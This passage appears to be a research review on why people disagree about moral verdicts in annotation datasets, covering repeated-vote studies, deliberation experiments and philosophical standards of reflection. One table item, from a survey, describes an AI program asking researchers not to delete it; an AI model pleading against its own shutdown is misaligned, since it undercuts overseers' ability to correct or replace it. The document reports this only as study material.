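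A second round of votes gives the missing number, the fraction r of people who change their answer. If s is the share of votes for one answer, the variance within people is r/2 and the variance between people is s(1 − s) − r/2. Suppose s is 60% and readers contradict themselves 25% of the time, the rate that Xu and Jurgens cite for language tasks. The variance within people would then be 0.125, just over half of the total of 0.24.

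This calculation assumes that the second answer is drawn independently with the same qᵢ. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are. Practice can make them look less steady, because their understanding of the instructions changes as they work, as Pradhan and colleagues note.

Even a perfect second round of votes does not separate several sources of variance between people. These include the sisters' opposed values, differences between groups, and differences in interpretation, as when some readers take "I should be there" as a promise both times.

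Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation more finely. In their model, the label that person i gives to case j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

- μⱼ is the interpretation of the case that people share.
- δᵢⱼ is the person's lasting departure from that interpretation on this case.
- βⱼ is the difficulty or ambiguity of the case for everyone.
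- ρᵢ is the person's general tendency, such as strictness.
- σᵢⱼₜ is the noise of the occasion.

The distinction between ρᵢ and δᵢⱼ matters for moral verdicts. One reader may condemn Tom because she condemns almost everybody (ρᵢ), while another is usually lenient but cares a lot about promises (δᵢⱼ). Separating ρᵢ from δᵢⱼ requires verdicts from the same person on many cases, and separating δᵢⱼ from σᵢⱼₜ requires repeated verdicts from that person on the same case.

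### Removing inconsistency from the votes

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, turned repeated answers into a correction for vote shares. They define a person's primary label as the answer the person would give most often over many attempts, without remembering earlier ones. For a two-way question, let f be the probability that a vote differs from the voter's primary label. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so

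r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Let p be the observed share of "wrong" votes and p* the share of people whose primary label is "wrong". The observed votes combine people who lean towards "wrong" and didn't flip with people who lean the other way and did: p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f. Solving for p* gives

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

If everyone has q = 0.6, then r is 0.48, f is 0.4 and p* is 100%. If everyone has a fixed view, f is 0 and p* remains 60%. The method separates the two populations completely, but the 100% describes people who are close to undecided, and reporting them as unanimous would hide that. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a person who switches between two answers might accept either of them.

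Few datasets contain enough repeated answers to estimate f for each item, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar vote splits. In their largest dataset, 4 to 10 people rated each of 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not. The dataset includes 100,696 repeated answers. Among comments with 55 to 60% "toxic" votes, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the formula then gives an estimate that about 65% of people have "toxic" as their primary label.

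Pooling cases by vote split removes the distinction between wavering and fixed views. If half the cases in a group resembled the wavering population and the other half resembled the population with fixed views, the average r would be 0.24 and the formula would give 64% for every case. The correct figures are 100% for the wavering cases and 60% for the fixed ones. A similar error can occur within a single case. Suppose half the readers have fixed views, split 60 to 40, and each of the others says "wrong" 60% of the time. The estimate is again 64%, although "wrong" is the primary label of 80% of these readers.

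To see how much disagreement remained after the correction, Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Its precision was 71% and its recall 41% against the raw votes on toxicity, and these rose only to 77% and 49% against the estimated primary labels. By this estimate, most of the disagreement about toxic comments was not momentary inconsistency.

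The correction is partial, however. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 instances in which one annotator had rated the same comment at least three times, and they took the annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single votes and accuracy measured on primary labels.

### Asking people to check their reasons

Asking annotators to explain their labels may expose a mistake that they would repeat in a second vote. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, each of them saw all the labels and explanations for every pair, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether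 each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "implies", but in the second round all four annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation given for this label. Another chose "contradicts" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two other annotators accepted this reason, but the one who gave it no longer did. The only label left was "neither", because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest, so the split among three labels had come entirely from errors.

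Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, yet 188 of the 500 pairs contained at least one error by this definition. Removing rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, and keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Part of the rise to 0.69 is a result of the procedure, because it deletes labels that other annotators reject. Plenty of variation remained after annotators had withdrawn their own errors, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair.

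Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the main source of error depends on how error is defined. If an error is any departure from the consensus label, errors vary mostly by sentence pair, with a standard deviation on the log-odds scale of 0.74 between pairs, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. Errors vary almost entirely by annotator if they are instead defined as labels that the same annotator later rejects, with a standard deviation of 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between pairs. Four annotators are too few to measure differences between annotators precisely, and some may have been more self-critical than others.

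For moral verdicts, the larger problem is that VariErr's annotators read other people's reasons before judging their own. Someone who then withdraws a label may have noticed a mistake or read a better argument. In the nursing-home case, a reader might give up her first verdict after learning how others weigh the father's absence. She would have changed her mind about the moral question, but VariErr would record her first verdict as an error. A moral version of the study could ask people to check their own reasons against the text before showing them other people's.

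The question also needs different wording. A person can find an opponent's moral argument sensible and still disagree with it, so an answer to "Does this explanation make sense?" doesn't show which verdict the person holds.

### More context or another rule

If different remedies reduce disagreement from different sources, seeing which remedy works can help identify the source. Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this in *Judgment Sieve* with ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic Wikipedia comments are. Each person marked the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, instead of giving a single rating. The average width of these ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement is how little the ranges overlap, compared with the overlap that chance would produce for ranges of those widths.

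Chen and Zhang used 50 word pairs and 50 comments, with about five people rating each item under each condition. In one condition, people saw more context, either a sentence using each word or the comment being replied to. In another, they received new guidelines. Other workers had produced the guidelines by discussing items in small groups and agreeing on a rule, such as that statements about policies are not toxic.

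Context reduced ambiguity among the most ambiguous 10% of items by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. The new guidelines reduced disagreement among the most disputed 10% by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. These groups contain only five items each, and items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time even if nothing changes. But that effect should appear under both remedies, and the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, nor did context significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones.

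Some remedies also made things worse. Guidelines increased ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because they gave people more factors to consider. Adding context to every item slightly raised average disagreement, though not significantly by the standard Chen and Zhang had set. When a simulation applied the matching remedy to each of the worst items, both average scores fell, but not significantly.

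The disagreement score would fail on the nursing-home case. Suppose ten readers each mark a tenth of the scale, six at the same place near "very wrong" and four at the same place near "not wrong". The ranges of two randomly chosen readers would overlap completely 47% of the time, while the average overlap expected by chance is about 10%. The formula would therefore count two firmly opposed camps as agreement. The distance between the centres of people's ranges would be a better measure here. A narrow range also doesn't guarantee careful reading, since a reader who missed the line about the brakes may be completely confident.

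If verdicts converge after readers learn why Tom cancelled, the readers had probably disagreed about the facts. Verdicts can also converge after a rule states that tiredness never excuses a broken promise, but readers may then only be applying the rule.

### Disagreements that survive discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let people conclude after a group discussion that no agreement was possible. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic, and deciding whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers first answered alone. The researchers then formed groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss the text in two rounds of written chat. Afterwards each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and a case counted as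 resolved only if all three chose the same label.

Before and after the discussion, workers also picked likely sources of the disagreement from six options: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, or personal taste. The answers differed by task. Before the discussion, 49% named missing context for the sentences about places, but only 4% did for sarcasm, where 43% named contradictory evidence.

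Schaekermann and colleagues analysed 308 groups, some of which had shrunk to two people with opposite views. If all members of a group attributed the split to personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about 12% of the odds for a group in which nobody did. The figure was about 23% when they attributed it to a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. Workers in resolved cases described noticing details they had overlooked or assumptions they had made, much as would happen if someone pointed out the missing line in the car story.

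However, this analysis used the sources of disagreement that workers named after the discussion. A group might call a question a matter of taste because it had failed to agree, so the results don't show that workers could have predicted which cases would be resolved. The payment rules also encouraged agreement. Workers could earn 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the expert answer, although that answer could be "irresolvable".

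For the sentences with a known correct answer, discussion made individual workers more accurate. Small comparison groups that reconsidered without discussion didn't improve, even when they saw how others had voted. Moral cases have no answer key, so a researcher can't check an agreement against one. Consensus might mean that someone spotted a missed fact, found an argument convincing or gave in, and the researcher would need the chat record and later private verdicts to tell which.

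### When a second round is impossible

Researchers usually can't return to the voters in an existing dataset. If the dataset records who cast each vote, annotators' votes on other cases can partly substitute for asking them again. If a model can predict a person's unseen votes from that person's other votes, then people differ in ways that persist from case to case. The variance the model explains is therefore a lower bound on the stable part of the disagreement. The rest may come from indecision or from firm views that people's other votes don't reveal.

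Gordon and colleagues used this approach for datasets without repeated answers, treating the prediction errors as flips. They could check it against repeated answers in a dataset that rated adult content on web pages. The estimated share of votes that were flips was 5.4% from repeated answers and 22.6% from predictions. They explain that the method relies on similar annotators, so it does poorly on stable opinions that only one person holds. If one of the sisters has a view of promises that no other annotator shares, the method would count her votes as noise.

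Group membership offers coarser evidence. Leonardelli and colleagues report that one team in the Learning with Disagreements competition found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most, but also noted the limits of relying on such features. A reliable difference between groups shows that the split in votes isn't pure chance, but it usually explains only a small part of that split. Suppose two equally large groups condemn Tom at rates of 70% and 50%. The variance between the groups is 0.01, about 4% of the total variance of 0.24. The remaining 96% could come from indecision or from firm disagreement among members of the same group.

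Groups may also differ for more than one reason. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) warn in *Jury Learning* that groups may disagree irreconcilably about labels. But groups may also disagree because they understand "I should be there" differently, in which case a clearer sentence would resolve the disagreement.

Written reasons give the most direct evidence about misreading. Someone who writes that the woman never mentioned the brakes when she sold the car has missed the warning. The vote counts in Scruples don't include such remarks, but the forum comments behind them do, so a researcher could look there. A comment without such a remark is only weak evidence that its writer read the story correctly, because a short comment may give a verdict without mentioning the facts behind it.

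A single explanation is weaker evidence of a person's lasting views than many explanations are. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation. The classifiers were right about 57% of the time from one label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Single explanations were hard to attribute in large part because people judging the same sentences mention the same things. The classifiers also relied partly on style, since surface features such as length and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify the writer 50% of the time. A moral probe trained on such explanations could likewise learn how a person writes instead of what the person values.

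## How far contested verdicts change when people answer again or reflect

Scruples has no second answers from the same voters, but psychologists have asked people the same moral questions several times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to twenty times which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In other experiments, people heard an argument, had time to think or took part in a discussion before answering again, which comes closer to reflective judgment than simply repeating the question.

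### Kidney choices over two weeks

In the larger of two studies, people judged 60 pairs of patients who needed a transplant in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers showed six of the pairs twice in every session, swapping the patients' sides and reordering their features to make the repeats harder to notice. In one of these six pairs, Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, has waited five years, has an elderly dependent, and could work 20 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain twenty years, has waited three, has no elderly dependent, is obese, and could work 40 hours a week.

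Boerstler and colleagues found that people were less consistent on contested pairs of patients, but most of a person's answers to the same pair still agreed. For each pair, they measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. They analysed the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. On three pairs, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was at least 99%. On the other three, the favourite got 53%, 63% and 72% of the answers, and average stability was between 86% and 88%.

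Part of this contrast follows from arithmetic. If 99% of all answers favour one patient, the average person can't have chosen the other more than 1% of the time. A pair that splits 53 to 47 could have an average stability anywhere from 53% to 100%, so the 86% figure is more informative. For the clear pairs, agreement and stability nearly match. A person who always chose the less popular patient would lower agreement without lowering stability, so the rare dissenting answers must have come almost entirely from people who usually chose the more popular one.

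### An estimate of how much of the split lies between people

These figures are enough to divide the variance of a contested vote into variance within people and variance between people. Boerstler and colleagues did not do this, so the division below is a rough estimate from their published averages.

For the pair with the closest vote, the total variance is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249. Someone who chooses their preferred patient a fraction m of the time has a variance of m(1 − m). If everybody had the average m of 0.864, the variance within people would be 0.864 × 0.136, or about 0.12. This is an upper limit, because any variation in m between people lowers the average of m(1 − m). The reported standard deviation of m is 0.144, which lowers the average by 0.144², to 0.097. With only 20 answers each, people look slightly more consistent than they are, and correcting for this raises the figure to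 0.10.

By this estimate, people's own inconsistency accounts for about 41% of the split and lasting differences between people for about 59%. The same calculation gives similar results for the other contested pairs, including one from the smaller study, which had 19 people.

| Vote on the pair | Average stability | Variance within people | Variance between people | Share between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
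| 53 to 47 | 86.4% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 59% |
| 63 to 37 | 85.8% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 72 to 28 | 87.9% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 59 to 41 (smaller study) | 89.7% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 68% |

The estimate assumes that each person's answers are independent and that their probability of giving each answer is fixed. The true share between people would be lower if people copied their earlier choices from memory, and higher if some changed their minds for good after a week, because the calculation counts such changes as wavering. The estimate also assumes that everyone gave a similar number of answers, because the vote share pools all answers while stability is an average over people. With 52 people, sampling error alone could put the share between people anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The other 30 of the 82 recruits answered too few questions to be included, so those who remained may be unusually diligent.

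A within-person variance of 0.10 means that two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, a little less than the 25% that Xu and Jurgens cite for language tasks. Nearly equal numbers of people would switch in each direction, so the vote share would stay near 53%.

People also varied widely around the average. On the closest pair, 15 people chose the same patient every time, while eight had a stability below 70%. The split therefore includes both people who firmly disagreed, like the two camps in the nursing-home case, and people who could hardly decide.

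### Which answers change

People don't seem to have wavered because they rushed. On the closest pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Boerstler and colleagues found that the wavering was better explained by how close the decision was for each person. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score both patients. On the contested pairs, answers tended to be steadier when the two scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). But the estimates used all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated pairs, so switching answers on a pair would itself bring its two scores closer together. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how the scores were estimated.

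*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. It also had more participants, 404 of whom completed at least three of five sessions, about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were less stable when the two options scored nearly the same under their own weights, and people who considered many features were less stable overall.

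Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session to see how decision rules changed. They found two main patterns. Among the 196 people with steadier answers, the rules tended to become simpler, as they relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them. Among the 153 people whose answers and fitted rules were both unsteady, the weights given to the features kept shifting between sessions with no such trend, as they would if many of the answers were close to random.

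A rule fitted to only 60 choices can shift even when the person's values don't. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect with artificial participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same artificial participant disagreed on 11% of their predictions, compared with 20% for real people, so more than half of the apparent change could come from the fitting. Fitting also affects the comparison between people. Models of two different people disagreed on 27% of predictions, which makes people look barely more consistent with themselves than with others. The repeated pairs measure this more directly and show a larger difference.

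Even real simplification is hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people may look at only one or two features to save effort. But people may also start with no settled view and form one by making choices. Early answers are the better guide to reflective judgment in the first case, and late answers are better in the second. Choices recorded without reasons aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

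### Dilemmas repeated a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, examined whether people change their verdicts for reasons. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. After about a week, an average of 14% of people had switched sides of the scale (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma), and another 11% had moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than a small shift around the midpoint.

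If people change a verdict for a reason, the change should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore asked a third time, a week later, and 241 people remained in the analysis. People who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing it in the third as those who had not. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the changes. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted whether people changed their verdicts.

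The extremity of these dilemmas probably doesn't explain why people were inconsistent. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as stable as answers to the dilemmas. Most changes on an unprompted second answer seem to come from opinions that were never settled, so they aren't evidence of what people would conclude after reflection.

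### Arguments and time to think

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried two ways of making people reflect. In one experiment, people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers before they judged moral dilemmas. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so it is tempting but wrong to say that the ball costs ten cents. Those who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian verdicts, which favour the greater good. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an online record of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the paper's findings, both of which failed. The more recent one, from 2023, found no such effect of the puzzles.

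In the other experiment, people read about adult siblings who have consensual sex, then read a strong or a weak defence of their conduct. The strong defence was more persuasive, but only when people had time to think, as one would expect if they were weighing the argument and not just reacting to it. However, the experiment compared people who read different arguments, so it measured the average effect on opinion, not how many individuals changed sides. Most people also condemn the siblings at first, so we can infer little from this case about a split like the one over the nursing home.

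In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a dilemma, read reasons for their choice, against it or both, and then chose again. Most kept their first decision whichever reasons they had read, though reasons against it changed slightly more minds than reasons for it. Ahmadi used a similar design in a Persian-language study of moral decisions and reasons, and also found that few people changed their decision.

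People may keep a contested verdict because they are defending an answer they have just given. Ahmadi's participants rated the reasons for their own side as better than those against it, which is consistent with this explanation. An experimenter would record the same stability if people had considered both sides fairly, so such results are not clear evidence that contested verdicts are reflectively stable. Asking for the first verdict some days before presenting the reasons might make people less inclined to defend it, though they could still remember what they had said.

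Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people gave up a moral belief after reading a compelling counter-argument, or after noticing that the belief clashed with a principle they accepted. So the small effects in Stanley and colleagues' study may depend on the quality of the reasons, and an experiment with weak arguments can't show that a verdict would survive strong ones.

It is also unclear in which direction reflection moves people. The puzzle experiment suggested that it favours the greater good. But Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. A researcher therefore can't correct a vote share for lack of reflection by moving it a fixed distance towards one kind of answer.

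### Discussion in small groups

Discussion can supply arguments that people wouldn't have thought of, but it also pressures them to agree. Suppose the readers who split 60 to 40 over the nursing home form random groups of three, and anyone who is outnumbered gives in. Every group ends up unanimous and 24% of people change sides, but the overall vote only moves to 65 to 35. Groups can therefore reach full agreement without anyone reflecting, while the population stays almost as divided as before.

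The largest experiment had a similar outcome. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) recruited 3,288 people from the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Participants rated four actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), discussed each in groups of three for at most two minutes, and then rated them again in private. Groups could report a shared rating or say they had none, and they agreed on one in about 73% of the discussions.

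Among people with extreme views, 45.5% changed their minds after the discussion, compared with 12.8% in a control group of 98 students who rated the actions twice with an unrelated quiz in between. The students were much younger than most of the audience, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable, but repetition alone can't easily explain so large a gap. Still, the audience's private ratings as a whole barely converged, judging by their standard deviations.

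| Action | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings have sex once, in secret | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to hide the family from soldiers | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| A couple choose an abortion in week 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI program that asks them not to | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

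The spread grew for three of the four actions. The average private rating moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5% of discussions and away from it in 41.1%. Navajas and colleagues conclude that groups agreed through mediation more than by majority rule. Groups were more likely to agree when the person with the middle rating was confident, and that person also had the most influence on the shared number. The middle rating can itself be extreme, as in a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, which helps to explain how a group can agree without becoming more moderate.

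Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, found that group members' ratings clearly converged after discussion. Groups of four rated ten dilemmas privately, discussed them and agreed on a rating for each, and then rated them privately again. In the 47 groups analysed, the average variance between members fell from 5.9 to 3.4, a drop of 42%. This drop doesn't show whether different groups' ratings also moved closer together.

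Other experiments found that private opinions did not follow the group. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2021) report in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* that groups reached more utilitarian verdicts than individuals did, but that the discussion left members' own judgments unchanged. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Discussion moved them towards a fair split, but the effect disappeared once they decided alone again.

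The conflict between these findings matters because only a lasting private change could be evidence of reflective judgment. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, like Navajas and colleagues, collected the final private ratings in the same session as the discussion, when people still remembered what their group had agreed. A study of reflection would need to ask for private answers again some time later. It would also need a control group that sees how others voted but not why, because a percentage alone weakened some verdicts in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

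A deliberative poll comes closer to this ideal. The organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced information and time to question experts and each other, and then survey them again. Searches found no such poll on a specific moral case. The nearest work is on politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate between small groups in the United Kingdom on topics such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants found its statements more acceptable than those of human mediators. But people can accept a common statement without changing their verdict. For example, both sides in the nursing-home dispute could endorse "families should try to care for each other" and still disagree about the son.

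### Whether contested cases move more

When people simply answer again, their verdicts change more on contested cases, both in the kidney data and within the arithmetic limits. There is much less evidence on how verdicts change after arguments or discussion. In the Buenos Aires experiment, groups whose members began further apart were less likely to reach agreement, which suggests that strong disagreement is hard to resolve in a short discussion.

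The results across the four actions support the same conclusion, but only weakly. The average rating moved most for the siblings, by 0.7 points, although that action had the smallest initial spread. It moved by only 0.3 points for abortion, which had the largest. However, an average near one end of the scale has more room to move towards the middle, and even the control students' ratings moved that way without any discussion. Navajas and colleagues also chose actions that would divide their audience, so there was no near-unanimous case for comparison.

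## What stability under reflection shows about a moral judgment

Experimenters can count how many people change their verdict after hearing an argument, but they must first decide how much reflection is enough. Two minutes of talking with strangers is probably too little. Philosophers have set much higher standards, and they disagree about what follows when people who meet those standards still give opposite verdicts.

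### Standards of adequate reflection

John Rawls set out a detailed standard in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), beginning with who counts as a competent judge. A competent judge has normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and knowledge of the facts of the case. The judge also looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for prejudice, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's verdicts out of this definition. He wanted those verdicts to support moral principles, and the support would be circular if he had picked the judges for accepting the principles.

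Only some of a competent judge's verdicts are *considered judgments*. These must meet seven conditions:

- The judge won't suffer for giving the verdict.
- The judge doesn't stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
- The judge has looked into the facts carefully, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- The judge feels certain.
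- Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times and places.
- The judge doesn't reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The verdicts in Scruples concern real conflicts, but they fail the condition of hearing everyone because only the poster tells the story. The kidney choices fail because the patients are hypothetical.

The condition that competent judges agree matters most here. Rawls imagined a case in which a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know. He thought none of their verdicts would count, because it is unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. By this rule, if the readers of the nursing-home story were all competent and split 60 to 40, none of them would have made a considered judgment, however firm their views.

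Rawls then looked for principles that would reproduce the considered judgments case by case. Jiang and colleagues place the idea that principles can also correct judgments in his later work, but the 1951 paper already contains it. Rawls observed there that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. His definition of a considered judgment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) no longer requires other judges to agree. Two people could therefore reach reflective equilibrium, with their principles and particular judgments fitting together, and still hold opposite views of what the son owes his father.

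No human being could meet the standard Roderick Firth set in 1952. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) summarises Firth's ideal observer as omniscient, omnipercipient (able to imagine everything vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. On this analysis, "the son did wrong" means roughly that any ideal observer would disapprove of his refusal. If one ideal observer would disapprove and another would approve, neither "he did wrong" nor "he did right" is true.

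The traits given to the observer can decide the verdict in advance. Firth left out love and compassion because he thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and his observer already had both. Campbell added benevolence, an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures, and arrived at a form of utilitarianism. An observer who cares only about welfare would probably give great weight to the father's needs and none to the desertion itself. Experimenters make a similar choice on a small scale if, for example, they ask people to picture the father's daily life before voting again.

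Critics also ask how anyone could know what an omniscient being would think. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) replies that people only need to predict the observer's reactions, just as they can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to echolocate. They can do this by learning more about the case, letting others point out their biases, and studying exemplary people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement. The comparison is weak because people can check a prediction about a bat by watching one. Choosing exemplars because one approves of their verdicts would also bring back the circularity that Rawls avoided.

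*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) deals most directly with people whose reflected wishes still diverge. It proposes that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of one person's reflected wish "spread" and its inconsistency "muddle". Agreement counts for more when wishes are strong and free of both, so a firm view held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Where humanity's wishes remain unpredictable, the system should leave options open, and if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should stop rather than guess.

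Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and gave no way to measure them. But if they were taken into account, two votes with the same 60% majority could have different outcomes. A determined minority could outweigh a majority of people who can hardly decide. In the nursing-home case, both camps are firm, so they would block each other.

### From the spread of votes to reflective status

A researcher who has only a single round of votes might hope to infer from them which verdicts would survive reflection. The argument would run as follows:

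1. A wide split in the votes marks a contested case.
2. Verdicts on contested cases are more likely to change on reflection than verdicts on agreed cases.
3. Therefore, the spread of the votes indicates which verdicts are reflective.

Under Rawls's 1951 definition, a verdict that divides competent judges can't be a considered judgment, so the conclusion would be true almost by definition. If a reflective judgment is instead the verdict a person would keep after reflection, people can hold opposite reflective judgments, and the argument needs evidence.

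Premise 1 is true by definition if "contested" means only that the vote share is far from 0 and 1, although eight votes are rarely enough to establish the share. But the word also suggests that people hold opposing moral views. In that sense the premise is false, because readers split on the car case even though many of them had simply missed a line of the text.

Premise 2 has some support. When people are simply asked again, they change their verdicts more on contested cases. There is little evidence about the effect of arguments and discussion, but a simple model predicts the same pattern. Suppose each reader's leaning is a number, above zero if the reasons for "wrong" seem stronger and below zero if they seem weaker. Leanings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an argument for the defence lowers each of them by 0.25. The share of "wrong" verdicts then falls from 50%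 to 40% on an evenly split case, but only from 99% to 98% on a near-unanimous one. The argument changes ten times as many minds on the contested case because more people are close to zero.

This result depends on the shape of the curve and the strength of the argument, and we can't infer either from the votes. In the nursing-home case, the leanings may form two groups, both far from zero. If so, the argument would change almost nobody's verdict. A near-unanimous vote may rest on a false belief that everyone shares. If correcting it lowers every leaning by 3, the vote falls from 99% to 25%.

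### Agreement and stability are separate properties

Vote shares before and after reflection can combine in four ways. The figures in the table are invented.

| Kind of case | Example | "Wrong" at first | "Wrong" after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and stable | A teenager trips a blind man for a laugh | 99% | 99% |
| Agreed but revisable | A teacher in 1900 forces a left-handed girl to write with her right hand | 5% | 90% |
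| Split and unstable | The woman sells the car with faulty brakes | 60% | 15% |
| Split and stable | The son refuses to pay for the nursing home | 60% | 60% |

The cases of the left-handed girl and the nursing home show that we can't infer from the spread of votes whether verdicts would survive reflection. In the girl's case, the vote on the teacher is nearly unanimous, yet most of those verdicts would not survive reflection. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find that a conviction people give up had come from a factual mistake or a narrow bias. A belief that left-handedness is a defect would be both. In the nursing-home case, the votes are widely split, but everyone would keep their verdict.

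Yudkowsky's examples of once-accepted practices are slavery, which seemed normal and harmless to many, and segregated buses. They show that a consensus can collapse, but they are imperfect evidence about reflection, because wars, laws and new generations also changed opinion. The consensus on slavery also left out enslaved people, who did not find slavery harmless, so a poll that included them would have shown a split. An annotator pool that leaves out the people a practice harms could likewise make a disputed question look settled.

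A defender of the argument can reply that spread only needs to be a probabilistic sign. Suppose annotators agree on 80 of 100 cases and split on 20, and that reflection would substantially change the vote on 5% of the agreed cases and 40% of the split ones. That is four agreed cases and eight split ones, or 12% of the total. Learning that a case is split then raises the probability of such a change from 12% to 40%.

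Disagreement among annotators would still be a poor guide to whether the judgment in an individual case is stable. With these numbers, 12 of the 20 split cases are stable, and people agreed on a third of the unstable cases. The real rates are unknown and could differ between family quarrels on a forum and questions of public policy.

### What a majority is evidence for

If a moral question has a right answer, the majority's answer might be evidence of it even if people haven't reflected on the question. The classic argument for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter picks the right one with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent once the right answer is fixed. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. With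 p = 0.6, it is 60% for one voter, 73% for nine and 98% for 101.

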